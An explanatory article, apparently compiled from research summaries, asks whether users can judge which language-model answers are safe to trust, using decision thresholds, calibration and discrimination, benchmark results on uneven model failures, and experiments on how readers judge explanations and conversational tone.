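# Can users tell which answers from a language model are safe to trust, and do cited sources settle it?

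## What makes an answer safe to trust?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now ask them questions they once typed into a search engine. Most of the answers are right, but wrong ones are scattered among them and usually read just as well, so a person reading a particular answer has to work out whether it is right.

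Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts an enormous body of text well. Further training, much of it based on people's ratings of its replies, teaches it to follow instructions. When a user asks such a model who designed a certain bridge, it generates the continuation that training has made probable, without looking anything up. For a famous bridge, that continuation is usually correct. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, states that the model "predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts".

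Many systems can now also search. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*. The system fetches documents that match the question, adds their text to the prompt, and instructs the model to base its answer on them. The model still generates its answer by predicting words, but it has relevant text to work from, and the system can cite the documents.

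Researchers call a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact a *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a date that appeared once or never in its training text from other things it has learned, but a date is still the likely continuation of the sentence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, proves that, in a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and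 models rarely get them wrong. Later training could teach a model to abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". But most of the popular tests that developers use to compare models give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Retrieval reduces factual errors but does not eliminate them, and it makes another kind of error possible. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the documents or instructions the model received. A model can make either error without the other. For example, if it accurately reports a mistaken web page, its answer is faithful to the source but factually wrong.

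### How likely is likely enough?

No source is certain, so "safe" has to mean safe enough for some purpose. Suppose that acting on a right answer brings a benefit *B*, acting on a wrong one brings a loss *L*, and ignoring the answer brings nothing. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, acting on it is worth, on average, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. That is positive only when

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

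An answer that clears this bar is a *safe case* for that user. If *B* = 1, the bar is 90% for a user with *L* = 9 and 99% for a user with *L* = 99. The same answer, with a 95% chance of being right, is therefore safe for the first user and unsafe for the second.

Kalai and colleagues use this rule, with *B* set to 1, to grade models. They state the penalty for an error in the question itself, so that a model can decide whether to answer. They report that at penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models they ran in February 2026 scored below zero on a set of short factual questions, and would have done better by declining every one. Their examples also show how much *L* varies. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for how many people an elevator can carry may do a great deal. It may do more harm if it is too high than if it is too low, which a single *L* cannot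 express.

The formula also leaves out the fallback that users often have, such as a reference book or a colleague. If the fallback is worth *A*, the threshold for trusting the answer rises to (*A* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*), so users with better fallbacks should demand a higher chance that the answer is right. With *L* = 9 and a fallback worth half as much as a right answer, the threshold rises from 90% to 95%.

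Some users already trust answers less when an error would matter more. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One trusted the information completely where an error would do no harm, but "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". This behaviour is sensible, because people should need more confidence in an answer before relying on it when the stakes are higher. Taken literally, though, the percentages are a little muddled, since higher stakes don't make an answer more likely to be wrong unless the important questions are also harder, which may well be the case.

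The user can also check. Say a check costs *c*, in time or money, and shows for certain whether the answer is right, and that the user drops a wrong answer. Checking first is then worth *pB* − *c*, and it beats accepting the answer unchecked when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

For the user with *L* = 9, an answer that is 95% likely to be right is a safe case, and acting on it at once is worth 0.50. Checking it first raises the value to 0.75, even after subtracting *c* = 0.20 for the check, and a check is worth making whenever *c* is below 0.45. This user should leave an answer unchecked only when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*, which is about 98% here and rises as *c* falls.

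Real checks are weaker than that. A check that catches half of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one is worth half as much, so the limit on its cost falls to 0.225. A check that catches every wrong answer and supplies the correct one is worth more, and the limit rises to (1 − *p*)(*B* + *L*).

Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without checking its accuracy. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because for a trivial question the expected loss, (1 − *p*)*L*, is tiny and checking isn't worth the time. But over half in the same study reported mistakes at work from relying on such output too much, so at least some of the skipped checks would have been worth making.

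### Calibration and discrimination

All of this assumes that *p* is known, but users do not know it. Suppose a system prints a percentage next to each answer. The usefulness of that percentage depends on two quite different properties.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches results. Kalai and colleagues borrow the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. When the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence percentages separate right answers from wrong ones.

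Suppose a system gives 100 answers, and 90 are right. If it labels every answer "90%", it is perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't show which answers are more likely to be right. Suppose it instead labels 80 of the answers "99%" and the other 20 "54%". If these labels are accurate, the first group contains 79.2 right answers on average and the second 10.8, for the same total of 90. Both labeling methods are calibrated, and the answers are equally accurate overall. But a user who needs answers that are at least 95% likely to be right would have to reject or check all 100 under the first method, and could accept 80 under the second.

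The gain has a size. A bar of 95% corresponds to *B* = 1 and *L* = 19, which gives:

| What the user accepts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| The 80 labelled 99% | 79.2 | 0.8 | 10.8 | +64 |

Labels can also discriminate without being calibrated. If the 80 answers are labelled "70%" and the 20 are labelled "20%", the labels still sort the answers as well as before, but a user who takes them at face value will reject every answer. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because a record of past results is enough to show that answers labelled "70%" are right 99% of the time, whereas changing a label that is the same on every answer can't show which ones are safer.

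A good calibration score is weak evidence that a model's answers are safe to trust. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that is always wrong but has no calibration error, because it attaches 0% confidence to every answer. A model that attached 0% confidence to answers that were always right would have the worst possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinated.

### Warranted trust

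Psychologists and engineers studied trust in autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and trust does not always lead to it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. The paper describes failures from relying on machines too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators refused to use automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

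Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when its level matches the machine's capability, and say it has good *resolution* when it rises and falls with that capability. This is the distinction from the last example, applied to people's trust. Someone who correctly believes that a chatbot is right nine times in ten has well-calibrated trust in it, but that belief alone gives their trust no resolution from one answer to the next.

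In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some groups of applicants than for others. A loan officer who learns which groups those are can trust the model for them, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. On their account, trusting a model to be correct depends on knowing the patterns that distinguish the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, which is different from knowing that its average accuracy is high.

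They also distinguish trust that turns out well from trust that has a proper cause. They call trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and the test is to imagine making the model worse and ask whether the trust would drop. In their example, a user trusts a model because of its polished interface. A well-funded team may produce both a good interface and a good model, so the user may never be harmed by this trust. But it is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the predictions got worse and the interface didn't change. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

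Trust in a single answer is warranted when it rests on good evidence that the answer is likely enough to be right, given the stakes. Two people might accept the same correct answer about a tax deadline, one of them because it reads well. The other has seen a careful test in which the system got 98 of every 100 such questions right, which is accurate enough for the purpose. Only the second person's trust is warranted, because only their method would have revealed a bad system. Two in a hundred of the answers they accept this way will still be wrong, but accepting them will have been reasonable.

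### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Research on how people use advice from machines mostly judges their behaviour by whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments in this field, uses *overreliance* to mean accepting wrong advice, *underreliance* to mean rejecting right advice, and *appropriate reliance* to mean accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses *overreliance* more loosely for any reliance on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, which could include accepting an answer that happens to be correct.

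A high score on final decisions is poor evidence of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis point out that if a system is accurate enough, people who follow all of its advice will do well without judging any of it. Many newer experiments therefore have participants decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Researchers can then count how often participants correct a wrong answer after seeing correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer after seeing wrong advice. They exclude cases where the participant's first answer matched the advice, because agreement doesn't show whether the participant was judging the advice.

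A deeper problem with counting mistakes is that the count can favor the user who does worse, as the table above shows. The user who accepts all 100 answers makes 10 mistakes, all of them overreliance. The user who accepts only the 80 makes 11.6 mistakes, of which 0.8 are overreliance and 10.8 are underreliance. The first user makes fewer mistakes but, at those stakes, ends up 164 points behind. The 10.8 right answers that the second user rejected were mistakes only in hindsight, since nobody who requires a 95% chance of being right should accept an answer with a 54% chance.

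*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the related argument that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. It proposes comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task, and dividing the shortfall in their performance into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other from failing to tell the available signals apart. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a general warning that the AI makes mistakes might lead people to follow it less often without making them better at judging when to follow it.

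### Where a signal could come from

Users need a signal that tells the 80 answers from the 20. A signal helps only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, and Bayes' rule shows how much more often. An answer that is 90% likely to be right has odds of 9 to 1, and one that is 99% likely has odds of 99 to 1, so raising an answer from 90% to 99% takes a signal eleven times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. The "99%" label in the example meets this standard, since it appears on 88% of the right answers and 8% of the wrong ones. Raising an answer from 90% to 95% takes a factor of only a little over two. Fluent, confident prose probably falls short of even that, because training produces it in right and wrong answers alike.

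Before reading an answer, a user could look to the question for a sign of whether to trust it, since a model is more likely to be right about a capital city than about an obscure person's birthday. A contradiction or an implausible detail in the answer might reveal an error. Experience with the system might show where it tends to make mistakes. The model might also state how confident it is, or decline to answer.

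Jacovi and colleagues illustrate trust based on sources with a doctor who cites respectable studies to support a diagnosis. They say the patient need not understand the studies, as long as the studies are respectable and their claims match the doctor's. The patient therefore has to check both conditions. A second doctor in their comparison has a long record of correct diagnoses. For a language model, the equivalent is a test run by someone else. The patient can learn little from that record about how well the doctor would diagnose an illness they have never treated. Similarly, test results apply to a user only to the extent that the test questions resemble the mix of questions the user asks, which engineers call the operational profile.

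## Can a user foresee from the question where a model will fail?

A user deciding whether to trust an answer before reading it can rely on the question's difficulty much less with a language model than with a person. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add two prices, so a manager who has seen them do the harder work well has little reason to check the easier work. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how much weaker this inference is for language models.

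### Difficulty as a guide

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group and let some of them use GPT-4, then the most capable model available (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, working paper 2023, journal version 2026). About half of the consultants developed and marketed a new shoe, in 18 steps. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the steps, worked 25% faster and earned much higher grades.

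The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but notes from interviews contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants made the right recommendation, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that the model processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and that consultants tended to follow it to the wrong conclusion. Graders who did not know the right answer found the recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent, even when they were wrong.

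Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI can and can't do a *jagged frontier*, because tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on either side of it. But they tested only one task beyond the frontier, which they designed to defeat GPT-4 and pretested to make sure it did. The result shows that skilled people can miss such a failure in their own field, but not how common such tasks are. The researchers also didn't ask the consultants to predict where GPT-4 would fail, so we can only infer from how the consultants used it that they didn't foresee the failure.

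Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested difficulty more directly. They ran 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from an open scientific collaboration. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions, and transformed text, for example by rearranging an agenda. For each type of task, the researchers found a measure that tracked how hard people expected a question to be, such as the number of carries in a sum. They converted this measure to a scale from 0 to 100, where 40 means people would expect the average person to fail 40% of the time.

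They used this scale to study three properties:

- *Difficulty concordance* is the extent to which a model's errors fall on the questions that people find hard and spare the easy ones.
- *Task avoidance* is how often a model declines or otherwise fails to give an answer, where it might have given a wrong one.
- *Prompting stability* is how little the results change when people put the same question in different words. The researchers used 15 natural wordings for each type of task.

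Difficulty predicted error, with accuracy falling as questions got harder in nearly every combination of task and model family. But even easy questions were not safe. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level of any task. The closest to a safe region was the easier science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. Avoidance didn't help users find the dangerous questions either, because GPT-4 almost never avoided one, and avoidance in general rose little with difficulty. In the terms of the last section, difficulty had some discrimination, but too little to identify a group of questions whose answers would meet a strict standard.

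Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The easiest questions were not always easy. One that asked for the largest city within 27 km of Toronto had a difficulty score of 92, so an error there would surprise few people. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. According to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a news release about the study from Universitat Politècnica de València, the same problems persisted in OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, and much better ones have replaced them.

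### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark from Google DeepMind, uses only questions that people find easy. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those with no steam. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question (the seed) and three variants that keep its logic but change names, order or visual details. Every model answered every prompt six times, without tools such as a calculator or search engine.

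Six attempts allow several kinds of score. Suppose that a model answers three prompts of a family correctly all six times, and the fourth prompt five times out of six. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts at the fourth prompt, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer. The scores are then:

| Score | What it measures | Fourth prompt | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Chance that one attempt is right | 5/6 = 83% | 23/24 = 96% (average) |
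| pass@4 | Chance that at least one of four attempts is right | 100% | 100% (at least one of 16) |
| pass^4 | Chance that all four attempts are right | 5/15 = 33% | 33% (all 16) |

One wrong answer in 24 therefore gives the family a score of 96% on the usual measure and 33% on the strictest. For someone with a single question, pass@1 is the closest of these measures to *p*, the probability that the answer is right. The strict family score, which Kelly and colleagues call family pass^4, is more useful for deciding whether a model does a kind of task reliably enough that users can stop checking its answers.

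The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single attempt, and they can solve at least one prompt in every family. But they average only 85.8% when all 16 attempts must succeed, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models scores 18.6%.

Most of that drop occurs because a small error rate compounds over repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, 16 in a row would succeed only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular prompts. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from prompts that it got right only some of the time.

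These error rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five older models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they filtered the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after this work was finished, so nobody chose the prompts to defeat those models in particular, but the prompts still test for weaknesses of earlier models. A language model graded the answers, although an audit found that only about 3% of those it marked wrong might have been defensible.

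People make mistakes on these questions too. Individual raters, working with pen and paper and no calculator, got 90.8% of the seeds right, even after the researchers had dropped every seed that fewer than three of four raters could solve. The best models therefore do better on a single attempt than a typical person. The models' errors are hard to foresee because they don't occur where a person's would.

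### Which easy questions go wrong

Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to misreading an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). The 73% partly reflects the mix of questions, since 58% of the prompts include a picture. But the models also do worse when there is a picture. Under the strict measure, the top nine models score 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images.

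So a user can learn something from the question alone. GPT-6.2 Astra passes about 97% of text-only families and 92.4% of all families, or odds of about 32 to 1 and 12 to 1. Learning that a question has no picture multiplies the odds by a little under three. By the last section's arithmetic, a signal of that strength could raise the chance that an answer is correct from 90% to 95%, but not to 99%. The factor may be different for single answers than for whole families, and someone who never uploads pictures gains nothing from this signal.

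Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do better on the types of question people found harder, so a user who judged by human difficulty would have been misled. Human raters did worst on mathematical and symbolic seed questions (76% right) and best on visual ones (84%), while the models got 98% of the mathematical and symbolic questions right and 83% of the visual ones. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that models do worse on questions people expect to find hard. But Zhou and colleagues compared easy and hard questions within one type of task, while Kelly and colleagues compared types of task, using only questions written to make models fail. That selection may explain part of the reversal. Where models are strong, as in arithmetic, a question that makes them fail might have to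 be so fiddly that people get it wrong too.

Predictions about a particular question within a category do little better. The models were no more accurate on seeds that all four raters had solved (89%) than on seeds that only three had solved (93%). Failing one prompt in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt, and the model solved the other three every time. Testing a model on a few similar questions may therefore tell a user little about whether it will get the next one right.

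Yet different models often fail the same prompt, so the failures are not arbitrary. Reviewers had checked that the four prompts in one spatial family followed the same logic, but 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That prompt produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three produced 11 in total. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* also found that models from different developers made identical errors on the hardest questions. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between two people who worked separately.

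The genetics study is also somewhat encouraging. Accuracy was close to the maximum overall, and the errors were concentrated in questions that required Bayesian probability or concerned knowledge that was still changing. A geneticist could learn to double-check those two kinds of question, even without knowing which ones the model would get wrong.

The user can change one more thing before asking. Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. Kelly and colleagues compared low and high settings. These are the strict family scores for four models:

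| Model | Mathematics and symbols: low | High | Vision: low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% | 85.3% | 35.9% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 77.3% |

With extra reasoning, the first two models go from getting about half of symbolic tasks right to getting nearly all of them right. Extra reasoning usually helps much less with pictures. On average across the 18 models, it raised the score for following strict constraints by 28.5 percentage points and the score for counting objects by 1.9. This makes sense if reasoning mostly catches slips in a procedure, because a model that has misread a picture will reason from the wrong facts. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing overall, so turning reasoning up helps only some models.

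### A boundary that can be read off the question

For a few tasks it is possible to draw a sharper line. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, defines a model's *zero-error horizon* as the largest size up to which the model solves every problem of a given type. If *T*ₙ is the set of all problems up to size *n*, and *C* is the set that the model answers correctly, then

horizon = max { *n* : *T*ₙ ⊆ *C* }.

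To find it, Sato keeps the wording fixed, has the model choose the most probable continuation at every step so that the output isn't random, and tries increasing sizes until the model gets an answer wrong.

One of the tasks is parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right for every string of up to four digits but called 11000 odd, so its horizon is 4. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Sato allowed no calculator, and the multiplication prompt told the model to reply with only the integer. Reasoning did not always help, as a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering often failed to notice that a short string of parentheses was unbalanced.

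An average can hide such gaps. Two of the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family each get 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons are 33 and 42. A user can also apply a horizon without expertise, because the size of the numbers is visible in the question.

The horizon has serious gaps as a guide to trust, though. A single error sets it, so it doesn't show how common errors are beyond that point, and GPT-5.2 might get nearly all three-digit products right. It also changes with the wording of the question. For one Qwen2.5 model it ranged from 26 to 43 across five ways of asking for the same product, and Sato advises using the lowest value from several wordings for critical work. Most importantly, it needs a task in which problems have a size and someone can check all of them, which rules out questions about tax deadlines or drug doses. The GPT-5.2 examples are also from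 January 2026, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so a current model may well get 11000 right.

### Why the errors fall where they do

Uneven training is the most natural explanation. Models tend to get rare facts wrong, like the birthdays in the last section, and users can partly foresee these errors by asking how obscure the fact is. Skills may be uneven for a similar reason. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI developer Andrej Karpathy, who argues that models "spike" in ability near domains such as mathematics, where developers can reward them for answers that a program can verify. That fits the near-perfect symbolic scores in Humanity's First Exam. But verifiability probably doesn't fully explain the unevenness, since a program can verify a count of coffee mugs just as easily once someone has labeled the picture.

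Sato tested whether coverage matters in multiplication by counting how often each product appears in C4, a large collection of web text. The smallest Qwen2.5 model was more likely to get a product right if it appeared more often, with a correlation of 0.27. In the largest model the correlation was 0.04. In the largest model, 90% of the errors differed from the right answer by a multiple of ten, up to 100, compared with 58% in the smallest. Sato concludes that small models mostly memorize products, while large ones have learned something like long multiplication but make mistakes when applying it.

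*Close enough?* (2026) found other regularities in multiplication errors. When a model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (even or odd) as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random guessing. Such regularities mostly make wrong answers look plausible, and do not make the errors easier for a user to foresee. In Humanity's First Exam, 40% of the failures that the researchers examined were off by one or had a single wrong element.

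A model can also fail because its training covered a similar question too well. In 8% of the wrong answers on that benchmark, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, overlooking the changed detail. This is one of the few causes of error that a user can spot in advance. When a question closely resembles a famous one but has a twist, the answer deserves more suspicion than the question's difficulty suggests.

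Chance is a second cause. Chatbots usually pick each word at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run, so a user who tried such a model once might have seen only the perfect result. Chance can't explain every error, since errors remained when Sato removed the randomness. Asking again may therefore expose an answer that varies, but not an error that the model repeats every time.

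The third cause is wording. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" and the right one to "3913 + 92 =". They found that training models to follow instructions made them less sensitive to wording, though some variability remained at every level of difficulty. Sato's comparison isolates the effect of wording because it changes only the request and keeps the products the same, whereas the variants in Humanity's First Exam change a problem's details as well as its phrasing. Users can choose their wording, but they have no way of knowing which of two natural phrasings will fail.

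### Shrinking failures and better tools

Much of the evidence supports the view that this problem is temporary. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, after the prompts for Humanity's First Exam were complete, so the choice of prompts should not favor either. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 85.7% with the older model to 93.4% with the newer one, and the strict family score rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compared models with and without built-in reasoning on a simple task that requires many steps. On the largest problems, two versions of DeepSeek without reasoning were wrong more than 90% of the time, while a version with reasoning was wrong about 1% of the time. The consultants' experience with GPT-4 in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would handle the same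 case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect tasks to move inside the frontier as new models arrive.

Tools remove many of the remaining failures, though a calculator doesn't help a model that has miscounted the keys in a photograph. Sato notes that a model with a calculator may have an infinite horizon for multiplication. The model still has to call the calculator, which it may not do for small numbers, and copy the result correctly into its answer. Even so, the tests by Zhou, Kelly and Sato all exclude tools, so they probably overstate how often a modern assistant gets arithmetic wrong.

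Users also have less need to foresee errors when a model makes fewer of them. If a model is right 97% of the time on questions that researchers chose for being treacherous, a user who needs 95% accuracy can accept every answer to such questions, but one who needs 99% still has to work out which answers are likely to be wrong. Rapid progress can make that harder, because what a user learns about one model's weak spots may not hold for the next. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scores 11.5 percentage points lower on families with images than on text-only ones, while Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores 45.5 points lower. A user switching from Terra to Hydrogen would have little reason to expect the larger drop unless providers published results by type of task, as *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) recommends.

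## Can people tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them or by experience?

A user who can't foresee an error from the question might still spot it in the answer, because the reasoning looks weak or because months of use have taught the user when to be suspicious. Experiments have mostly found little support for either possibility. The one clear exception is that people do learn how reliable a chatbot is if they are promptly told which of its answers were wrong.

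### Judging an answer by its explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. They had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answer trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

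For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability that the model gave its chosen letter. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". The participants never saw these probabilities.

The researchers then scored readers and models on calibration and discrimination. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping the answers by confidence. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence.

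| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

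With ordinary explanations, readers greatly overestimated the models on the exam questions, partly because the researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence and so included far more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. A reader who expected a chatbot to be good at trivia would have been about right in general but overconfident on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were much worse than the models' own confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, because both were tested on the same answers.

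A discrimination score of 0.59 helps a user very little. Suppose a reader approves 59% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones, which gives that score. Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.4, so an answer that was 90% likely to be right becomes 93% likely. A signal of the same form with a score of 0.75, the score of GPT-3.5's own confidence, would triple the odds and raise the probability to 96%.

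In the second experiment, with another 179 people, the researchers varied the explanations. They instructed the models to write that they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of their real confidence. Some explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short, and some gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. But they told right answers from wrong ones no better with long explanations (0.54) than with bare statements (0.57), so the extra reasons raised trust in right and wrong answers alike. This suggests that most of the 0.59 in the first experiment came from the question and the answer, and hardly any from the explanation.

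Readers may judge answers by appearance even more when the material is hard. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written errors as credible.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations are so uninformative. People who rate replies during a model's training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so training may make explanations more convincing than they should be. And once a model has given an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. This was hard to avoid in the experiment, because the prompt gave the model its answer and then asked for an explanation. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers might reveal more about whether the answer is right. The three models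 in the study are also old, and their successors make far fewer mistakes on such questions.

Readers trusted answers most when the model wrote that it was sure and least when it wrote that it wasn't, so the researchers estimated what would happen if this wording matched the model's real confidence. They did this by keeping only the existing ratings where the two happened to match, rather than by building such a system. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65% or lower and "sure" ones when it was above 75%. Among the ratings they kept, discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. At 0.69, a reader's approval would raise the chance that an answer is right from 90% to about 95%.

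These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still higher than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

Better judgment did not lead to better answers. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and across the experiments they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve their choices because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted, though outside an experiment they could have looked it up.

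### Tone, and the effect of having an answer at all

A conversational style makes false answers more believable. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, ran an experiment with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. The assistant gave all of them false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers think conversation suppresses the stereotype that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments, which would otherwise make people wary.

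The experiment also varied the warnings and checks participants were given. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could click it if they wished, and the rest had no way to check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that trust fell only among people who clicked, and that nearly half of those with a choice did so. The people who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with. Since every answer was false, the study also can't show whether friendliness makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just makes all answers more believable, including true ones.

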